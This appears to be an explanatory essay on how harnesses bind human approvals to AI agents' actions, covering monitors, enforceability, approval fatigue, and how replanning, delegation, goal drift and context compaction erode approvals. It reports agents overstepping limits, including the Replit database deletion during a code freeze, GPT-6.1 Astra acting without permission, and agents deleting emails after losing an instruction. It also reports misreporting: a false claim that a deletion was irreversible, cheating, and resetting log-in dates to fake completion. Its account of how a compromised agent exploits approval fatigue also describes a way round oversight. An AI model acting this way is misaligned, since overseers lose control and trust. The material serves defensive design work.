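They also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. For an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, blocking reduced the share of 120 malicious runs with unsafe effects from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks with blocking and 104 without it. Results for a second small model were similar. The cases came from only 24 templates, and the monitor had a complete record of events. When the researchers removed part of the record, the monitor found 64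 per cent of the violations that depended on earlier steps. Blocking every unknown case then cut completion of the harmless tasks to 77 per cent.

A person who relies on the composed sentence will also rely on the monitor's mistakes. If the monitor misses a link, the reader sees a harmless-sounding sentence backed by evidence that appears complete. Hossain and colleagues didn't test whether people notice wrong or incomplete statements, but they recommend doing so.

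### Approval fatigue

People also have to keep reading the prompts. On its page about building auto mode, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93 per cent figure alone doesn't show that people approve without reading, because it doesn't measure how many prompts deserved a refusal. If 93 per cent of the prompts were for harmless commands, an attentive user would accept the same share.

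Anthropic later put the rate at 97 per cent and acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its August study is more informative because it replaced one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

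Fatigue built up during the session could explain the decline but not most of the misses, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, when they had seen few prompts. The testers may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Anthropic used the study to support replacing prompts with its classifier, which is a reason to want an independent replication. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests even with the plainest screen, but reviewing requests was their whole task.

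Frequent prompts also lead people to give broader approvals. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A person who tires of approving exact commands may therefore approve a class of commands they have never examined.

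A compromised agent can make this worse by repeatedly asking for approval. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on the number of pending requests in any of the seven agent runtimes where they could test for one. Their own gateway has such limits, but in simulations with an imperfect approver, repeated requests still succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time.

Users often find something to disagree with in a plan. They reject 39 per cent of plans, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. It could also mean that plans need changes more often, or that people reject a plan as a way of asking for a revision.

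### What each object demands of a reader

For the administrator, the three objects require different kinds of knowledge.

| Object | What she has to read | What she has to know | What she can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command | One line | How the tool works, and who currently matches 90 days | The employee on leave, who isn't in the text |
| The effect | 42 names | Which of these people still work for the company | One wrong name in a long list |
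| The goal | One sentence | Which means the agent might choose, and which limits to set | A limit she hasn't thought of |

A command is the quickest of the three to read, but judging it takes the most outside knowledge. Reading it more closely doesn't help, because the names are in the account system and the employment records are elsewhere. The approver could spot a wrong number of days only if she knew the right one.

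Judging an effect takes less technical knowledge than judging a command, but more patience. The harness can make this much easier. For example, it could look up each person's status in the personnel records and put "41 former employees, 1 employee on leave" above the list. It must take the statuses from the records, not from the agent, and tie the approval to them as well as to the names, so that a change in anyone's status voids the approval. The goal also affects what the summary should include. Employment status matters here because she asked to remove leavers, but if she had asked to free storage space, the size of each account would matter more.

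A person can judge the goal most easily as a statement of what she wants, since she wrote it. Approving it as permission for the agent to act requires her to foresee what the agent might do, because it hasn't yet chosen its means and no approval screen can list them. She also has to notice any missing limits herself, because the screen can show only the limits that the harness will enforce, in the form it will enforce them.

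I think a better approval screen helps people judge the effect more than the command or the goal, because the facts they are missing already exist when they are asked to approve, and a machine can fetch them. The experiments don't test this directly. Hossain and colleagues' best interface showed the restriction, the exact call and the consequence together, and nobody has compared similar groups of people who were shown only the command, only the effect or only the goal.

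## Which of the three a machine can check at execution

The administrator is asleep when the maintenance window opens, so the harness has to check the agent's call without her. It can always compare the call with the stored command she approved. It can check the effect if it has access to the current accounts and a description of what the operation does to them. It can also check that the call stays within a stated limit, but checking a single call can't show that the agent will reach its goal.

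### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of requirement on a running program. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an endless sequence of states, in which a program that stops repeats its last state forever. A property *P* is then a set of runs, and the definitions are:

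- *P* is a **safety property** if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
- *P* is a **liveness property** if every finite beginning, whatever it contains, has some continuation that lies in *P*.

"The agent never deletes an account that is not on the list" is a safety property. If the agent deletes one of the three new accounts, it breaks the rule at that step, and nothing it does later changes that. "The agent eventually deletes every leaver's account" is a liveness property, because an agent that has done nothing so far could still finish tomorrow.

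Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property, which requires that something never happen, and a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happen. Any instruction precise enough to be true or false of a single run can therefore be split into these two parts.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines which policies a monitor can enforce by watching each step a program is about to take and stopping the program before a forbidden one. A harness that refuses tool calls is such a monitor. Its decisions can depend on what has happened so far but not on what will happen next. It can't allow a violation that a later step might correct, because the program might stop before taking that step. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that any policy a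 monitor can enforce under these conditions is a safety property.

One of his examples is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it can't make the seller provide it, because the seller can stop acting altogether. Likewise, a harness can prevent the agent from deleting the wrong accounts but can't make it delete the right ones.

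Some safety properties are also impossible for a monitor to enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule against logging in for three time units after a failure, because it controls the logins. It can't enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, because it can't stop time from passing. So the harness can enforce "no deletion after the approval expires" but not "all deletions finished by 6 a.m."

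Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied a more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton. It can hold back a program's actions, respond to the program as if they had taken place, and release them once the whole sequence is acceptable. This lets it enforce some requirements that are not safety properties. For example, if every run that does anything must include an audit entry, the monitor can hold back every action until the program makes the entry. Database transactions and staged execution use the same idea.

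The method fails when an action has to reach the outside world before anyone can tell whether the sequence was acceptable. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that needs the reply to an email. The administrator's goal has the same problem, because the licence bill falls only after the accounts are gone. The harness therefore can't hold back the deletions until the bill falls.

### Applying this to the three bindings

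Literal binding is a safety property. The harness can check it immediately because the check requires only the submitted call, the stored call, and a record of whether the approval is still valid.

Effect binding is also a safety property, since it forbids any change outside the approved set *A*. But the harness has to check the change before it happens, so it needs the current state *s* and a reliable model of the operation. The 90-day command is easy to model because the harness can run the command's account selection as a query, much like EffectGuard's dry run.

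Intent binding has two parts. The first is whether the effect stays within the limits *L*, which is an effect test with a general condition instead of a list. The second is whether the call serves the goal *G*. This depends on later events, so a model that judges it is making a prediction. For example, deleting 39 accounts lowers the bill only if the supplier charges per account and nobody creates new ones. A call that only reads the staff directory does not lower the bill itself but may be a necessary first step.

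Code can check the item constraints in AP2's mandates, for example that a checkout contains exactly the shoes and socks the buyer asked for. This check prevents a wrong purchase, but it can't show that the buyer's goal was met, because an agent that never buys anything also satisfies it.

A monitor can't enforce every limit exactly, either. Suppose the administrator adds that nobody outside the personnel department may learn who is on leave. Whether a message reveals this depends partly on what the agent would have written if the facts had been different, and a single run doesn't contain that information. Schneider gives this kind of requirement, known as information flow, as an example of a policy that no monitor of his kind can enforce exactly. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as "send no messages after reading a file", but this would block every message the agent tries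 to send after opening the personnel records, including harmless ones.

### Why a program's text doesn't settle its effect

The harness can model `accounts delete` because the operation is fixed and documented. An agent may instead submit a script it has just written, and Rice's theorem (1953) limits what any checker can learn from such a script. The theorem covers any property that concerns what a program does, rather than how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

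To see why, suppose a checker in the accounts example could decide, for every script, whether it would ever delete an account outside the approved list. For any program *M*, one could write a script that first simulates *M*, without letting it touch the accounts, and then deletes one unlisted account. The script deletes that account if and only if *M* eventually finishes. The checker could therefore determine, for any program, whether it finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

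The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every script, but a checker can still analyse many ordinary scripts correctly and refuse the rest. Such a checker wrongly refuses some scripts but never wrongly permits one. A company can also restrict the agent to operations with known effects. Running the script in an isolated copy, as Caper does, shows what the script did in one run from one starting state, which is enough if the harness keeps the result of that run.

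Literal binding avoids the problem because it compares texts. But the theorem does limit the canonical form. The harness can detect that two commands differ only in spacing, but no algorithm can detect every pair of scripts that always do the same thing, so some harmless rewrites will need a new approval.

### Conditions every check needs

A correct test doesn't protect anything if the agent can bypass it, so every consequential action has to pass through an enforcement point, a component outside the agent that can refuse the action. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has identified every way to send one, including those deep in the system. An agent that finds a database password in a configuration file could delete accounts without going through the gateway.

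*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) requires an inventory of every credential, process and network route that could produce a protected effect. In the paper's test deployment, all 39 items either passed inspection or did not apply. But the software can't discover a route that nobody has listed.

The program that requests a verdict must also enforce it. *ToolContractGate* returns HTTP status 200 (success) even when its decision is "block", and puts the decision in the response body. A host program that checked only the status code would run the blocked call.

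The checker also needs trustworthy information about the current state. ToolContractGate verifies a tool's interface description at startup, and later edits to the file did not affect its decisions until someone restarted it. Iyer and Babu (2026) point out in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* that if a gate relies on tools' declared effects, an attacker can mislead it by forging a declaration, without having to persuade the agent.

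The agent shouldn't supply the state either. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this with version numbers, which a database can raise each time a record changes. A write goes ahead only if the record still has the expected number. Of 3,456 proposed actions, 4.9 per cent led to unsafe writes when the language model supplied the expected number, and none did when the harness used the number it had recorded. One small model, Phi-4-mini, often gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes that number happened to match the record's new one after a dangerous change.

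Finally, the check and the write have to form a single step. Zheng and colleagues tried reading a record, checking it, and then writing to it separately. In a deliberate worst case, they placed a change between the check and the write, and 45.5 per cent of the trials ended in an unsafe write, the same as with no check. With randomly timed changes, the separate check let through at most 0.2 per cent, because so little time passed between the two steps.

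The usual solution is to put the condition inside the write, for example "disable this account if its owner's employment has ended", so that the database checks the condition and makes the change together. This can still fail when the condition concerns a different table. In one test, the database was told to delete a stored file only if nothing else referred to it, while another process was adding a reference. The deletion went ahead in all 100 trials, because the database had checked the condition before the new reference became visible. When both processes had to lock the file's record first, the database blocked every such deletion.

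### What happens when a clause is missing

Zheng and colleagues also asked what the condition should contain, using 16 operations on computer infrastructure. One was disabling a departed employee's account. For that operation, the database had to check that the person's employment had ended, the account was still enabled, company policy allowed the action, the record was intact, and nobody had already done it.

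This condition would protect the account of the employee on leave, which a comparison with the approved list would not do. The protection comes from the request to remove leavers, but someone first has to translate "people who have left" into a field a database can check.

The researchers compared conditions of this kind with two version checks, one on the record itself and one on a counter for the whole system. All three stopped every dangerous change that the conditions covered. The check on the record's version also blocked 80 per cent of the actions that followed 1,600 harmless changes, such as an audit note added to a record. The system-wide counter blocked all of those actions, and the conditions blocked none.

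The researchers then removed one clause at a time.

| Clause left out | What gets through | Unsafe writes, as a share of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Policy still allows the action | Actions whose permission someone has withdrawn | 8.0% |
| The record still has the required status | Actions based on an outdated status, for 13 of the 16 operations | 6.4% |
| Nobody has already done it | Repeats of actions that the agent couldn't see had succeeded, for 4 of the 16 | 4.0% |
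| The record is intact | Nothing, because the check for repeats catches the same cases | 0.0% |

Without the status clause, the harness could delete the account of a former employee whom the company had rehired that afternoon. The last row shows why testing clauses one at a time can mislead. The integrity clause looks unnecessary when removed alone, but when the researchers also removed the check for repeats, the harness let through partly completed actions that either clause would have caught.

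They also tried five dangers that no clause mentioned, such as an expired approval. The conditions missed all five in every trial. The check on the record's version stopped three of them because it detects any change in the record. The other two changed data outside the record, which none of the three checks detected. A specific condition therefore avoids needless refusals but covers only the dangers its author thought of. The percentages depend on the mix of changes in the experiment, so they don't indicate how often each fault occurs in practice.

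### Checking the action and the permission together

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* tests whether rechecking only part of what an approval depended on is enough. Its system ties each approval to the exact action and to the facts that made that action permissible, such as who holds the authority and which policy applies. The experiment used 10,302 tool calls that an agent had proposed in AgentDojo. After approval, a separate program changed the circumstances, which left 5,899 calls valid and made 4,403 invalid.

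| What the system checked | Invalid calls that ran | Valid calls that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, but only at approval | 100% | 100% |
| The exact action, at execution | 60.5% | 100% |
| The state and authority, at execution | 39.0% | 100% |
| Both, at execution | 0% | 100% |

The second row is the closest to literal binding. It stops a substituted action but still allows the approved one after someone has withdrawn the authority for it. Every version allowed all the valid calls, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more often.

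The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the changes were artificial and affected the kinds of fact the system records. On a set of 2,560 attacks from other researchers, the full check let 25 per cent of invalid effects through. Most of these broke rules about facts the system doesn't record, such as where a piece of data came from. An earlier version refused valid calls because it compared an internal identifier that could change even when the permission stayed the same.

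### Letting the service compare versions

In AID-Guard, the service that holds the data makes the final comparison. When an authorization depends on data that can change, the service must enforce the approved version when it makes the change. It can use a lock, a version number, or an ETag, which is a label a web server gives to one version of a resource. A request can include the ETag of the approved version, and the server rejects the request if the resource has since changed.

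Each AID-Guard authorization covers one indivisible effect. If a deletion of 42 accounts could succeed for some and fail for others, the gateway has to split it into 42 requests or reject it. If it splits the administrator's deletion and records the version of each account, the three new accounts have no authorization, and the requests for the two accounts that her colleague deleted fail without affecting the rest. Each of the other 40 deletions goes ahead if the account's record hasn't changed. A corrected telephone number would block the deletion of that account if the account system raises the version number for any edit. The account of the employee on leave would still be deleted, because its version matches the approved one.

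Tong and colleagues also address the case where a connection drops and the gateway can't tell whether a deletion took place. AID-Guard keeps the approval reserved and doesn't issue a replacement until the service confirms that the original request had no effect and can no longer take effect. The researchers tested this in 30 trials with the payment company Stripe, cancelling a payment request and then trying to confirm it. Stripe rejected each late confirmation, and exactly one replacement payment went through. If a service can't confirm this, AID-Guard leaves the outcome marked as uncertain.

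In tests with AI agents, requiring each action to match an exact approved list lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 35.4 to 43.8 percentage points.

### The three bindings compared

This table lists errors on the assumption that the administrator wanted to remove the accounts of everyone who had left, and no others, to lower the licence bill. Intent binding has two rows because a machine can check its limits but not its goal.

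| Binding | Input needed | Kind of test | Time of verdict | Typical false permit | Typical false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | The stored call, the submitted call, and whether the approval is still valid | Equality | At once, before the call runs | The 90-day command, which also deletes the account of the employee on leave | A call naming only the 39 leavers |
| Effect | The approved changes, the current state, and a model or trial run of the operation | Whether one set of changes lies within another | Just before the change becomes permanent | Deleting the account of the employee on leave, which is on the approved list | Deleting the account of a leaver who passed 90 days after the approval |
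| Intent: the limits | Limits in a form that code can read, and current records such as employment status | A condition on the effect | Just before the change becomes permanent | Deleting a leaver's account that the company must keep for a court case, if nobody wrote that limit down | Deleting the account of a leaver whom the personnel records still list as employed |
| Intent: the goal | The request, and a forecast of what will follow | A judgement | A prediction beforehand, and a firm answer only afterwards | Deletions that don't lower the bill, because the company has paid for a fixed number of licences | A preparatory step that looks irrelevant |

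The harness can compare the next licence bill with the last one, but by then the accounts are gone.

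## How replanning weakens each kind of approval

Now suppose the agent submits the planned command during the maintenance window and the command fails. The account system deletes at most 25 accounts per call, and the command matches 43, so the system returns an error and deletes none of them. Under effect binding, the harness would already have refused the command because of the three new accounts, so the agent would be stuck either way. The agent therefore looks for another way to finish the task.

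### Six ways to change course

The table shows what the agent might do next and how each binding applies to it. The goal is still to lower the licence bill, and the agent may still touch only leavers' accounts. For the last row, suppose the administrator also said at the start, "Don't delete any account I haven't seen."

| Change | What the agent does | Literal | Effect | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
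| New arguments | Tries 180 days instead of 90, which matches 20 leavers on the list | refuses | permits | permits |
| Another method | Deletes the 40 remaining listed accounts directly in the database | refuses | permits, if the approved effect is only a list of names | refuses, because of the employee on leave |
| Smaller steps | Sends 40 calls, one for each of those accounts | refuses all 40 | permits all 40 | permits 39 |
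| Delegation | Tells a second agent to "delete the inactive accounts", and that agent sends 43 single calls | refuses all 43 | permits 40 | permits 39, and any new account that belongs to a leaver |
| An easier goal | Resets the log-in dates, so that no account counts as inactive | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| A lost instruction | Forgets what the administrator said and deletes the three new accounts | refuses | refuses | permits, if they belong to leavers and the recorded limits omit her instruction |

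Deleting the accounts directly in the database removes the same 40 names as deleting them through the account system, but it may skip the month in which the company can still restore them. A list of names doesn't show this difference. In the delegation row, the first agent's paraphrase leaves out the list, so the second agent includes the three new accounts. An agent might switch to the easier goal because a new dry run would then find no inactive accounts, and the agent could mark the task as complete.

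### What happens to a plan after a failure

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, measured how replanning changes a plan, using 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. The agent wrote a plan of subgoals and tried to achieve each one by clicking and typing, while a language model checked its progress. If a subgoal kept failing, the agent could revise the plan once, either continuing from its last success or starting again. The researchers compared the plans with reference plans built from steps that human experts had marked as essential.

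With the main model, gpt-5-nano, the agent's first plan contained exact matches for 60.6 per cent of the steps in the human plans, and its revised plan contained matches for 56.1 per cent. When the agent wrote its plans in PDDL, a formal planning language, the share fell from 67.7 to 59.0 per cent. The agent completed more subgoals and more tasks after replanning, even though its revised plans were less like the human ones.

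The experiment's instructions may have caused part of the drop. An agent that judged its first plan salvageable had to list only the remaining steps, so steps it had already finished could count as missing. That might explain much of the drop for PDDL, where missing steps rose from 2.2 to 14.5 per cent, but it doesn't explain the drop for plans in ordinary language, where missing steps hardly changed. In those plans, the agent mostly split steps. The share of human steps that it broke into several smaller ones rose from 29.5 to 33.8 per cent, and the share of its own steps with no human counterpart rose from 29.4 to 35.0 per cent.

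A language model graded these matches. The tasks involved no approvals, so a departure from the human plan was not necessarily an overstep. The study also found that when the agent got stuck, it often searched the web or guessed an address, and about 17 per cent of all its actions took place outside the website it was supposed to use. In one run, it had to select an amusement park from a menu, but it opened the deals page of a different park, then tried the same failing menu option three times.

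Opening the wrong page wastes a few seconds, but the same guesswork with an administrator's credentials could delete the wrong account. In *SABER: Small Actions, Big Errors*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared departures in read-only actions with departures in state-changing ones. They ran three models on simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer, and counted how many more or fewer actions of each kind a run had than a successful reference run. (This SABER is not the task set of the same name used to test Caper.)

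Each additional difference in state-changing actions cut the odds of success by 87 to 96 per cent in the airline tasks and 55 to 92 per cent in the retail tasks, depending on the model. (These ranges come from the paper's results table; its abstract swaps the airline and retail labels.) A difference in read-only actions cut the odds by 1 to 19 per cent. For GPT-5 in the airline tasks, one state-changing difference would lower an 80 per cent chance of success to about 34 per cent, while one read-only difference would lower it to about 79 per cent.

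Some of this gap follows from the task itself, which is to change a booking correctly. The measure compares only numbers of actions, so deleting the wrong account would count the same as deleting the right one. A run can also depart from the reference without any replanning. Still, the result suggests that a binding can be more tolerant when a new plan changes what the agent reads than when it changes what the agent writes, provided the data it reads isn't sensitive.

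### The exact command: more prompts

Literal binding doesn't weaken when the plan changes, because any call that differs from the approved one fails the comparison and the agent has to ask again. If the agent deletes the 40 accounts one at a time, the administrator gets 40 prompts. If it deletes them in batches of 25 and 15, the administrator gets two. If approvals are single-use, even an identical retry needs a new approval.

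The weakness comes from approval fatigue, which pushes people towards standing approvals. The administrator might approve every command that begins with `accounts delete` so that the agent can finish without waking her. She would be giving this broad approval while the agent was trying one variation after another, when she could least predict its next command.

Nobody has measured how often failed steps lead to standing grants. Anthropic's figures on prompts and rules don't separate requests that follow a failure from others. A defender of literal binding could point out that the rule worked until the administrator replaced it. But whether people will keep using a binding matters when choosing one, and frequent replanning makes literal binding more tiring to use.

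The number of prompts depends partly on which actions the harness treats as risky. In Cuadron and colleagues' tasks, only 14 to 18 per cent of steps changed anything, so a harness that let the agent read without approval would interrupt about one step in six. Failed attempts would add more prompts.

### The effect: a moving baseline

Effect binding works much better when the agent changes its method. The 180-day command and the 40 single calls pass because every deletion is on the approved list. Problems arise when the agent's own steps change the state the harness uses for comparison.

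Suppose the harness ties the approval to a version of the account list. When the agent deletes a first batch of 25 accounts, the list changes, so the approval lapses before the second batch of 15. Either the administrator approves again, or the harness automatically updates the version after each of the agent's steps. The automatic update avoids another prompt, but it also makes anything else the agent changed in the meantime part of the new starting point.

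A description that contains a condition is riskier, because the agent may be able to change which items meet it. Suppose the administrator approved "delete accounts marked as departed", and the account system has no limit on deleting such accounts. The agent marks all 43 inactive accounts as departed, then deletes them in one call. Marking the accounts is a separate change, but the harness might allow it without a prompt because it destroys nothing and is easy to undo.

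The changes that the description covers depend on the current state. Before the agent marked the accounts, the description covered only accounts that someone else had marked. Afterwards, it covers all 43 deletions, so the harness permits the call. A fixed list of names doesn't have this weakness. A condition such as "if the owner's employment has ended" is safe only if the agent can't edit the employment records.

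Steps that a person approves separately can also add up to a result that nobody approved. Suppose two of the leavers are the only owners of a shared payroll mailbox. Deleting both accounts leaves the mailbox with no owner, which a dry run of the original bulk command could have reported. If the agent instead requests 40 single deletions at once, each dry run starts while both owners still exist, so none reports a problem.

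The subset test can't catch this either. The harm comes from the combination of deletions, but each deletion lies within an approved set, and so do all of them together. Running each dry run after the previous deletion would reveal the problem when the agent reached the second owner, provided the description covered mailbox ownership, but the first owner's account would already be gone.

### The goal: room to reinterpret

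Because an approved goal survives a change of method, nothing prompts the administrator to look at the new method after the bulk deletion fails.

The slides from the University of Texas at Austin illustrate the danger with a program that is given the goal "fix grades and notify everyone" and credentials for the live system. The program doesn't work out whose grades to change, what to change them to or whom to notify until it is running.

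People write limits with a particular method in mind, which weakens the argument by supporters of intent binding that the limits rule out unreasonable methods. "Touch only leavers' accounts" is a useful limit on an agent that deletes accounts. But if the agent instead cancels the company's support contract with the software supplier, the bill falls and no account changes. This plan passes both parts of the intent test, though the administrator never considered the contract. The more a new plan differs from the old one, the less likely the old limits are to apply to it, and the less intent binding restrains the agent.

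Checking that the agent follows its plan doesn't help. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) score an agent separately on fulfilling the user's goal and on following its plan, because an agent can follow a plan that doesn't solve the problem. Their definition of following the plan covers each "planned (or replanned) step", so the standard changes whenever the plan does. An agent that decided to cancel the support contract and then cancelled it would score well on following its plan. The goal score stays tied to the user's request, but it applies to actions the agent has already completed.

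### Goal drift

An agent can also move away from its goal gradually. *Technical Report (2025)*, by Arike and colleagues, defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions. The researchers had agents trade simulated stocks while messages and events pushed them towards a competing goal. All the agents tested drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period under such pressure.

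Newer models did better in the same simulation. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximize profit, while news and messages from stakeholders urged them to cut emissions. They measured drift from the agent's holdings:

*drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that work against it) / total budget*

The score is 0 when all the money serves the goal and 1 when all of it works against the goal. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near 0.

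The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had held to the goal on their own, continued in the wrong direction. Some other models seemed to identify the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

Switching to a stronger model partway through a task resembles delegation more than a retry after an error. If a cheap model starts the account clean-up and treats "inactive" as "departed", a stronger model that takes over with its history may repeat the mistake.

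Another experiment tested whether a temporary subgoal outlasts its purpose. The agent had to minimize emissions until it reached a threshold, then maximize profit. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the longer version of the first phase ended, most identified the new goal and invested new money to suit it, but kept the stocks bought for the old goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected this within ten steps. An agent can return to the approved goal and still leave the results of an abandoned subgoal in place.

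Each trading experiment used ten random starting points, and all the models date from 2024 or 2025. Early results from a second simulation, of an emergency room, suggest that the influence of another agent's history depends heavily on the setting. The experiments also applied steady pressure instead of blocking a step. They show that a goal can shift during a run, but they don't measure how often a failed call causes the shift.

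### Losing an instruction

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time. When the text of a task exceeds that limit, the harness replaces older text with a summary, a process called compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on a task close to the administrator's. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete from an inbox, and added, "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorize any deletions.

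The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it. When the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so losing the instruction explains much of the problem but not all of it. The test used one model, gpt-oss-120b, and the sessions were not fully independent because they combined 20 random starting points with five ways of telling the agent to continue.

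Summaries tend to lose limits more often than goals. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 instructions that users gave in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary dropped 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8 per cent of those about what the agent should not do or touch. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the task, which does not include the limits. An agent can also recover many product details from its own files, whereas a limit may exist only in the conversation.

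Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In a separate experiment, the task came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of them and the tenth about two, although the harness had asked the model to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. The lost rules don't explain why agents started cheating in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

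Salle and colleagues found that summaries kept 81 per cent of users' instructions overall, whereas the systems Wang and colleagues tested kept only 17 per cent of the instructions planted in long conversations. Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller models and often joined unrelated conversations, which may have made a single instruction easier to lose.

Compaction doesn't affect the approved call or the approved list of changes, because the harness stores both outside the conversation. It can affect intent binding when a limit appears only in the conversation, because the summary may keep the goal and drop the limit. The agent would then have broader permission than the administrator gave.

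### Replit and GPT-6.1 Astra

The Replit deletion of July 2025 involved a limit of this kind. According to the slides from the University of Texas at Austin, it happened on the ninth day of an eleven-day project, after repeated instructions to freeze the code. The destructive command was `npm run db:push`. The agent then claimed that nobody could undo the change, but a restore later worked.

Besides the lack of human review, the slides attribute the deletion to a freeze that existed only as words the model could ignore, and to a single credential that gave access to both the development and live systems. They don't mention a failed step or a lost instruction, so they aren't evidence that replanning caused it. Literal approval might not have prevented the deletion, since the command's text doesn't show which records it would destroy.

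OpenAI found a related problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On 28 September 2026, it said it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that, in tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe.

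NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had also become less likely to give up when a task got hard. All three articles draw on the same Wall Street Journal report, and none names replanning as the cause. But Jain described a difficulty that any agent faces when a step fails. The agent has to push through obstacles to be useful while staying inside the permitted scope, and OpenAI has found it hard to balance the two.

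## Checking a changed plan against the original approval

When an agent changes its plan to get past an obstacle, it needs to know before it acts whether the new plan is still in scope. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes that a change of plan should itself need authorization. The agent may consider any plan, but before a new subgoal takes effect, a checker outside the agent compares it with the task the person approved.

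### The root task contract

The person approves a structured record, the root task contract, which a program can read. Its main parts are:

- the permitted operations and the orders in which they may happen
- forbidden states, which the system must never reach
- the resources the agent may use
- obligations, such as a review that someone still has to carry out
- the condition that must hold for the task to count as finished

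Suppose a subgoal fails and the agent wants to replace it. The procedure has five steps.

1. The agent submits a structured description of the new subgoal, including everything it might do and what would count as finishing it. The agent's explanation in ordinary language carries no weight.
2. The checker takes the steps already carried out and works out what the contract still permits after them.
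3. It confirms that everything the new subgoal might do lies within what remains permitted and never leads to a forbidden state.
4. It confirms that the new subgoal adds no resources, drops no obligations, and still achieves the larger goal it belongs to.
5. It returns a verdict.

Let *S* be the set of permitted sequences and *t* the steps already taken. The agent may still continue with any sequence *u* for which *t* followed by *u* is in *S*. The set of these continuations is written *t*⁻¹*S*. If *U* is the set of continuations the larger goal still allows and *N* is the set the new subgoal might produce, step 3 requires *N* ⊆ *U* ∩ *t*⁻¹*S*. Because this test counts the steps already taken, a new plan can't restore a budget that the agent has already spent. Step 4 rules out easier goals, such as resetting the log-in dates.

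The checker allows the new subgoal, denies it if it finds a specific violation, or returns "indeterminate" if it can't decide, for example because a fact is missing. An indeterminate verdict blocks the agent just as a denial does. If the policy or a relevant fact has changed since the last check, the checker suspends the run until the plan passes again under current conditions. Changing the contract requires the person's approval and starts a new run.

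Even after a plan is allowed, before each operation the checker confirms that the plan still permits it, then reserves that exact operation for a single use. The component that carries out operations may run only the reserved one, and a relevant change before it runs cancels the reservation.

Santos-Grueiro tested how agents respond when an owner withdraws approval, or changes a fact it was based on, partway through a task. Giving one GPT model a tool for looking up the current status cut its unauthorized completions from 25 to 2. The remaining two are a reason to keep the check outside the agent.

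### The same step, allowed and refused

In Zhu and Wang's main example, an agent has to diagnose a failed software deployment. The contract permits the agent to select an unreviewed version of the program, record a review, and send the service's real users to the selected version, but forbids sending them to a version that nobody has reviewed.

| Steps already taken | Next step | List of permitted operations | Contract |
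|---|---|---|---|
| Select the unreviewed version | Route traffic to it | permits | refuses |
| Select the unreviewed version, record a review | Route traffic to it | permits | permits |

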